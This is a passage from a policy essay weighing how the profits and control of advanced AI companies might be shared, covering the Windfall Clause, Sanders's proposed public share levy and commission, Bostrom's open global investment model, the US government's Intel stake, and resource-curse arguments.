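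Spending the money on services would let Congress direct it where people need it most. Munis notes that Texas and New Mexico have used their state funds mainly for education. But it is hard to tell whether such spending adds to existing budgets. If the AI fund gave schools $50 billion, Congress could cut their existing funding by the same amount and use the savings for a tax cut, leaving the schools no better off.

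The commission that voted the public's shares could also affect how much money Congress had to spend. Its directors could press companies to lower their prices or delay a product, which might reduce the fund's earnings.

### People in poorer countries

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and would get nothing from Sanders's payments, though AI could still harm many of them. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that new technology hurts poor countries in two ways. It favours skills that their workers often lack, and modern supply chains make it harder for these countries to compensate by offering cheaper labour. Poor countries could also lose customers if automation left people in rich countries without wages to spend on imports.

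A poor country can't tax the profits that an American company reports at home. A tax on the company's local sales might raise little and provoke American tariffs.

Rich governments have rarely given much of their tax revenue to other countries. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. Members of the main donors' group spent about 0.33% in 2024, or $212 billion. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. One company paying the full $251 billion under the Windfall Clause would give more than the whole group gave in 2024.

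Money is only one way to share the benefits of AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues discussed three: sharing resources such as computing power and data, giving people access to AI systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. A country with its own data centre would depend less on foreign companies, but it would need electricity and trained staff, and powerful chips could be misused. Cheap access to a good model could help a clinic immediately, but the provider could cut it off later. Cash lets people choose what they need, but it arrives only if there are proceeds to share, and it doesn't give a country its own AI industry.

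### Letting the world buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, who first suggested that companies promise to share extreme profits, proposed another way to include foreigners. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can. Under his model, one or more companies would develop AGI within rules set by their home government, and individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in those companies.

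Bostrom thought this more practical than asking governments to build AGI together through a new international organisation, because stock markets and company law already exist. A country that owned shares would have a legal claim on the profits and wouldn't need to rely on another country's generosity. It might also feel less pressure to race ahead with its own project.

People have to pay for the shares, and the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth. Norway's fund holds around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If it bought the same proportion of Anthropic at the November price, its stake would be worth about $20 billion, or $3,500 per Norwegian. Malawi has roughly four times as many people as Norway, and the same stake would cost more than Malawi's economy produces in a year. A charity could buy shares on behalf of poor countries, but somebody would have to give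 it the money.

Open investment also depends on the home government respecting foreign shareholders. Sanders's levy would dilute their holdings along with those of all other shareholders. Foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares. If they own the same proportion of the companies in the bill, more than $1 trillion of the $7 trillion fund would come from people abroad, who would receive none of the payments.

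### A promise to the world or a law in one country

The Windfall Clause could do far more for poor countries than an American tax, but only if a company signed it, earned a windfall and paid. A 21% tax on $2.4 trillion of profits would raise $504 billion. Before the cuts of 2025, the United States spent about 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid. If it sent the same share of this tax abroad, people in other countries would get around $5 billion, compared with nearly all of the $251 billion under the Clause. On average, they would get more from the Clause even if it had only a 3% chance of being signed and honoured.

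If ten companies shared the same profits, the tax would still send $5 billion abroad, but the Clause would raise only $12 billion. The Clause would then need more than about a 42% chance of being signed and honoured for its expected contribution abroad to exceed the tax's.

Americans would usually do better under the tax, since most of the revenue would stay with them. Someone who cares equally about people everywhere has to weigh that large and fairly reliable gain for 4% of the world's population against an uncertain gain for everyone else. The uncertain gain could still matter more, because $100 helps someone living on $3 a day much more than it helps most Americans.

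A company willing to send the money abroad might still need its government's approval. COVAX, an international scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. By January 2022 it had delivered only about half of that, partly because rich countries had bought so many doses first and India had restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier. A government facing mass unemployment might likewise tax or block transfers of hundreds of billions of dollars to other countries, even if the contract required them.

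A national law could avoid that problem by reserving part of the money for people abroad. If Congress set aside 5% of the $350 billion a year that Sanders expects, people abroad would receive $17.5 billion, more than the Clause would raise from the ten companies. Each American's payment would fall by about $51 a year. Congress could restore that amount in any later budget by ending the payments to people abroad, who can't vote in US elections.

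## Whether sharing the money changes who holds power

A company could give away hundreds of billions of dollars a year and still decide alone which AI systems to build and when to release them. Many people on the left object to pledges for this reason. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the Windfall Clause "does not distribute control" of advanced AI and might worsen the imbalance between the companies that have the technology and everyone else.

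They sympathized with the objection but mostly avoided the question of who should control AI, which they considered harder than who should benefit from it. They acknowledged that a fuller discussion might conclude that everyone should have a say.

### What a signatory would keep

Under the sample brackets, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of gross world product, would pay the distributor $251 billion and keep about nine tenths of its profits. The distributor would get no votes in the company, even if it were paid in stock, because O'Keefe and colleagues specified non-voting shares. It could sue over a missed payment, but it would have no right to object to a product launch or to be told about one in advance.

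Antitrust law might not reduce the company's power either. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law allows a monopoly as long as the company did not win or keep it by unfair means. If one company took the whole market simply by building the best AI, a court might have no grounds to break it up.

Governments could still regulate the monopoly. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the Clause to make regulation either easier, because the company and its shareholders would have less money to resist it, or less necessary, because the public would share the monopoly's profits. Critics have reason to worry about the second argument, since people who received payments would have to weigh the benefits of any new rule against a smaller windfall.

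Under the sample brackets, if a safety rule reduced the company's profits, the recipients would lose proportionally more than the shareholders. If the rule cut profits by 10%, to $2.16 trillion, the company's payment would fall by 19%, from $251 billion to $203 billion, while the profits left for shareholders would fall by 9%.

### How payments could still shift power

Defenders of the Clause can reply that money is a source of political power, so giving some away leaves a company with less power, but at this scale the effect would be small. Candidates and outside groups spent roughly $15 billion on the 2024 US federal elections, and the company would earn that much in less than three days, even after paying the distributor. A 50% tax on its profits would also have little effect, because the company would still have $1.2 trillion a year.

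The distributor might do more good as a check on the company's power. One per cent of its income would be $2.5 billion, more than half of what all companies and interest groups spent on lobbying the federal government in 2024. That could pay for independent safety testing, investigative journalism and lawsuits. Groups that rely on the company's profits may hesitate to challenge it, but the distributor could give them endowments invested in other industries, which they would keep even if the company failed. They could then expose a dangerous plan by the company but would have no power to overrule it.

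A secure income could also give ordinary people more bargaining power. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued that a basic income would work like a strike fund that never runs out, because people who can pay the rent without a job can refuse bad terms. But the payments would have to be much larger than those proposed. Equal shares from the Windfall Trust would be about $30 a year, and even the $1,000 that Senator Bernie Sanders hopes to pay is less than a typical full-time American worker earns in a week. A strike also works only if the employer needs the workers, and the case for these payments assumes that AI may replace them.

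Payments might even reduce public pressure on the company. O'Keefe and colleagues counted the payments' calming effect on politics as an advantage, and hoped that people expecting payments would press governments not to interfere with signatories. Both effects are serious drawbacks for anyone who wants the public to control AI, because that control would probably have to come from the same public pressure.

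### When a public stake carries control

Owning shares doesn't guarantee control either. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, so a public fund that bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have just under 5%. Even if the fund bought all of them, the founders could outvote it on almost every shareholder decision, and the trustees who hold the Class T share would still elect most of the board.

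A small stake gives a wealth fund little power over a company. In November 2025 Norway's fund, which owned about 1.1% of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than 75% of the votes cast were in favour. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes, so the fund could not outvote him even if all the other shareholders sided with it.

A small shareholder can sometimes win board seats when no single investor controls the company. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded other investors to elect three of its candidates to the twelve-member board. Large public pension funds in California and New York supported it. But the new directors did not turn Exxon away from oil, and in 2023 the company agreed to buy one of the largest American shale producers for about $60 billion.

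O'Keefe and colleagues considered a more ambitious plan, a Sovereign Automation Fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone voting rights they could not sell. They counted this partial control as an advantage over the Clause. But they expected company boards to resist with a "poison pill", a rule that lets the other shareholders buy new stock cheaply once one buyer's stake passes a limit, often 10% to 15%. If the fund bought 15 of the 100 shares in Tarn, the invented company, and the other shareholders then bought 85 new shares at half price, the fund's stake would fall from 15% to about 8%. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it would be impossible to buy meaningful control of Alphabet, Google's parent, at any price because of its share structure.

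A government can get around such defences by demanding special rights. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* describes how the Trump administration used its power to approve a Japanese company's 2025 purchase of U.S. Steel to obtain a golden share, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants. A few months later, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant but reversed the decision after officials threatened to use the veto. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the Chinese government's investments in AI companies also often include a right to take part in decisions.

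### What Sanders's commission could block

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public's shares to carry real power. His office says the commission managing the fund would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people" and push for policies that help them.

Shareholders vote on only a few matters, mainly mergers, changes to the company's charter and board elections. With half the votes, the commission could block any merger or charter change. Managers, supervised by the board, decide when to release a model or lay off staff, so the commission could affect those decisions only through the directors it elected.

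At many companies, the commission could probably elect all the directors. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, has one class of voting stock and millions of investors, some of whom don't vote. A commission with exactly half the votes would have a majority of those cast if even one other shareholder agreed with it or didn't vote. It would then have much more than a veto, because it could choose the whole board, which could replace the chief executive.

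The commission would have less power at Anthropic. The U.S. Senate bill would give the public half of every class of stock, including Class T, whose holders choose most of the board. The commission and Anthropic's trustees would then have equal votes on those seats, and neither could fill them without the other. If they disagreed, the existing directors would normally stay in office. The same could happen at OpenAI, whose nonprofit also appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock.

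A divided board can stop a company from doing anything that needs new approval, such as signing a huge contract for a data centre. It has less power over work already under way. If half the directors wanted Anthropic to stop training a model and the other half did not, the managers could carry on under the approval they already had.

The bill would also make it hard for the commission to slow several companies at once. It bars the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates their "competitive conduct". If its directors at OpenAI and Anthropic both demanded a six-month delay before releasing new models, a court might find that they broke this rule. They could argue that safety testing isn't competitive conduct, but the bill makes no clear exception for it.

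The commission could instead delay one company and let its rivals continue. That company's ordinary shareholders would strongly object, because it would lose customers. A fund that owned half of every large American developer would have less reason to object, because its gains at the rivals would offset much of its loss. But the delay would not slow the industry much if customers switched to a different model.

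### The president's power over the commission

Under Sanders's bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had used the same standard to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this protection was unconstitutional.

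The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling formally covers only the FTC but leaves similar removal protections at dozens of agencies in doubt. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to fire them at will. On the same day, the Court let Congress keep protecting governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from at-will removal because of its distinct history.

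Sanders could argue that any investor votes its shares and that doing so involves no executive power. However, the commission would be part of the Treasury, vote stock that the government had taken through a tax, and use those votes to pursue public goals at private companies. It would also lack a history like the Federal Reserve's. The FTC, whose members the president can now fire, would have to enforce the separation of AI companies from their other businesses.

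The president would have to choose the commission's members from lists of candidates, which the Senate majority leader would supply for four of the seven seats and the speaker of the House for the other three. The Senate would have to confirm each choice. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but the minority party's leaders would not write any of them. The party's senior committee members would only have to be consulted on five of the seats.

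A president could also fire commissioners and leave their seats empty, because the bill sets no minimum number of members for a decision. One or two loyal members might then cast half the votes in most of the country's leading AI companies. A president who opposed the fund could fire all seven. If a shareholders' meeting at Anthropic could go ahead without the fund, the founders' remaining half of the Class F votes would make up 50.1% of those cast, putting the founders back in control.

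The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to the ruling by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a larger majority, for agency decisions. If the AI commission needed five votes to use its shares, no party could decide alone, because each could hold at most four seats. But the president could stop the commission from acting at all by firing three members.

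The voluntary stakes that President Trump favoured might come with even fewer protections. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the earnings would go to the Treasury, where Congress would have to approve any spending, or to a separate fund that the parties would fight to control.

### How the government behaved at Intel

The government's stake in Intel gives some idea of how an administration might treat shares in AI companies. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that the chipmaker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of the company, mostly in return for grants it had already been awarded, and Tan kept his job. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reported on court filings suggesting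 that Intel had little choice.

On paper, the US government's stake in Intel made the company's managers more secure. Intel announced that the government would get 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion in total, but no board seat and no special access to information. The government also agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so other shareholders who wanted to overrule the board would need about 55.5% of the remaining votes instead of 50%. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* quotes Intel's warning that the stake "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders".

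The deal did give the government some influence over Intel's direction. If Intel sells majority control of its factory business within five years, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. The government wants to keep chip production in the United States, so this term discourages Intel from selling the business, which lost $10.4 billion over four quarters, according to eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry*.

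Officials used their other powers to help Intel find customers. According to eWeek's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the administration encouraged Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX to work with Intel. Nvidia needs government permission to export its best chips, and SpaceX depends on government contracts, so both had reason to agree beyond the merits of the deal. By July 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth more than $40 billion.

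The administration's efforts to help Intel suggest that officials will use public power to raise the value of a company the government partly owns. They don't prove that owning shares changed the administration's behaviour, because it had wanted to rescue Intel from the start. The case is also limited evidence of how a government would regulate a company it partly owns, because the administration had little reason to slow Intel down.

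Nobody has much power to check what officials do with such stakes. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) contrasts them with the $700 billion fund that Congress created to rescue banks in 2008. That fund had a special inspector general who reported every quarter, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. The closest thing to a legal framework for the recent stakes is a law written mainly for investments in developing countries.

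Intel's shareholders have sued the company and the government. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) welcomed the lawsuit, saying the shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do. By then the administration had made about 30 deals like Intel's. When TIME asked Trump in October about taking a stake in AI companies, he replied, "I might", and added that he had many deals of that kind.

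### Owning and regulating the same companies

A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company grows, even if the growth is dangerous. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. It noted that the incentive to help such companies grow would suit Trump's existing preference for light regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* argues that under Sanders's plan, the government would also tilt the market towards companies it owned.

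Regulators seem to treat public bodies more gently. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to be punished. Regulators may have been reluctant to fine another part of government because taxpayers would pay. An AI company in which the public owned half the stock would be a less extreme case, but the public would still bear part of any fine.

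Sanders's fund would make the cost of regulation easy to see. His office values the fund at $7 trillion, so if a strict safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion. An annual payout of 5% of the fund would then fall by $35 billion, or about $103 per person.

Taxes create the same conflict on a smaller scale, because a government that collects 21% of a company's profits also loses revenue when profits fall. But lost tax revenue builds up over many years, while a share price can fall within minutes of an announcement, so officials and voters would see the whole expected loss at once.

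Public ownership could also make a government more careful. Private shareholders receive a company's profits but bear little of the harm it does to others, whereas the whole population bears nearly all of it. Suppose an AI product would earn a company $4 billion and cause $10 billion of damage to other Americans. Its private owners would want to release it unless the company had to pay for the damage. If the public owned half the company, it would gain $2 billion and lose $10 billion, so a commission acting for everyone should refuse to release the product.

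That argument works only if the commissioners count the damage as carefully as the profits. They would know the fund's value every day, while harm to people's jobs, privacy or safety might take years to measure. The bill directs them to promote workers' welfare and public safety, which should help, but it does not specify how much money they should give up for either.

### What happened in countries with oil

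Dividends might also leave people with less political power than wages do. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a version of this argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and slower growth than their wealth would suggest.

A government that depends on taxes needs its people to earn money, so it has a reason to build schools and roads, and people can threaten it by striking, leaving or refusing to pay. If its income comes from oil instead, it needs only the oil field and the people who guard it. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have a similar effect. Companies would replace junior staff first and then more senior people, until governments and companies could get most of their income from AI. They would then have little economic reason to invest in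 ordinary people or listen to them.

A dividend would support people whose work is no longer needed, but it wouldn't make them needed again. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits, but he did not offer an elected national parliament. The spending also shows that people still had some leverage, since the king was worried enough about unrest to pay to prevent it.

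Researchers disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over a much longer period and found that becoming dependent on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Some countries may have had weak institutions before they found oil.

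Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and most of its budget comes from sources other than its wealth fund, so the state still needs people who work and pay tax. The United States would also start with elections and courts, but if AI did most of the work, its government would get a much smaller share of its income from workers than Norway's does. Unlike oil, AI could also replace officials, police and soldiers, whose refusal to follow orders has sometimes stopped rulers from abusing their power.

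This danger applies to the Windfall Clause, a tax-funded basic income and Sanders's dividend. Publicly owned shares with voting rights could give people a new kind of leverage, but only if the public could control whoever cast the votes. Drago and Laine put more hope in making AI tools widely available, so that people remain economically useful, and in strengthening democratic institutions before governments stop needing workers.

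### Who could slow AI development

Most of the proposals give the public no direct power to delay or redirect a dangerous AI project.

| Scheme | Who gains power over the company | Could they delay a new AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause or founders' pledges | Nobody | No |
| Cash tax on profits | Nobody | No |
| Tax on computing power | Nobody directly | It would make training more expensive |
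| Non-voting shares | Nobody | No |
| A 5% voting stake | A public fund, slightly | Not against a controlling founder |
| Golden share | The government | Yes, if its terms cover new models |
| Sanders's 50% levy | The commission | Probably at some companies, but others could reach a deadlock |
| Direct regulation | The government | Yes |

Public ownership is not necessary for what the last row describes. The government owned no Anthropic shares when it made the company withdraw its models in June 2026. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) asks why anyone who wants to regulate AI companies would bother to buy shares in them first.

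One argument for public ownership is that directors learn things regulators don't. They can ask about a model while the company is still planning it, and can object to a risk that no law mentions. A regulator usually needs specific legal authority to act on a risk, and Congress has been slow to create any for AI. But Congress could give inspectors the right to see a company's plans without taking half its stock, and such a law would probably be easier to pass.

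Cameron also argues that a fund can't restrain AI companies for long while depending on their value. The fund would have to sell shares to raise money, and each sale would reduce its votes. If it kept the shares and used its votes to slow the companies down, the share price would fall. The $7 trillion estimate uses prices from before the government took half the votes with the stated aim of being able to slow development.

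Slowing a company down for safety can conflict with paying people a dividend from its profits, though a slower company isn't always worth less. A commission that prevented a disastrous accident might save the whole industry from a ban. But a delay that reduced everyone's payment would be harder to justify if it seemed afterwards to have prevented nothing. Alaskans overwhelmingly opposed spending their fund's earnings on public services, and a commission that cut people's AI dividend for safety might face similar opposition.

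Congress could weaken this conflict by giving the money and the power to different bodies. A wealth fund could hold non-voting shares, sell them gradually and invest in other industries. A separate safety agency could hold golden shares that pay nothing and allow it to veto only specified decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed a test, so its staff would lose no income by using the veto. Voters would still receive the dividends and could press Congress to restrain the agency, and the president could probably fire its leaders. But the pressure would be less direct than on a commission that did both jobs.

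### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about values. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the benefits of AI should be shared widely whoever controlled it. Sanders objects to a few billionaires making decisions about AI, even good ones. Evidence that private boards had been careful might reassure O'Keefe and colleagues, but it would not address Sanders's objection.

Other parts depend on facts that people could check, such as whether a president may fire members of a commission that votes shares, which the courts can decide. If they allow it, Sanders's plan would give the White House far more influence over AI companies than he intends, and Congress would need a different design.

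Researchers could also compare, over time, the 30 or so companies in which the government has bought stakes with similar companies in which it has none. If the first group received fewer fines, more contracts or weaker rules after the government invested, critics would have good evidence that ownership corrupts regulation. Intel and its rival AMD would be an obvious pair, although officials had reasons besides the stake to favour Intel.

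It will take longer to learn whether public investors would give up money for safety, but a first test could come soon. State pension funds can now buy Anthropic's shares, and other shareholders may propose resolutions asking the company to delay or limit risky models. The founders could outvote the pension funds, so the resolutions would probably change nothing at Anthropic, but the funds' votes would show whether people who manage public money are willing to support a slower and possibly less profitable company.
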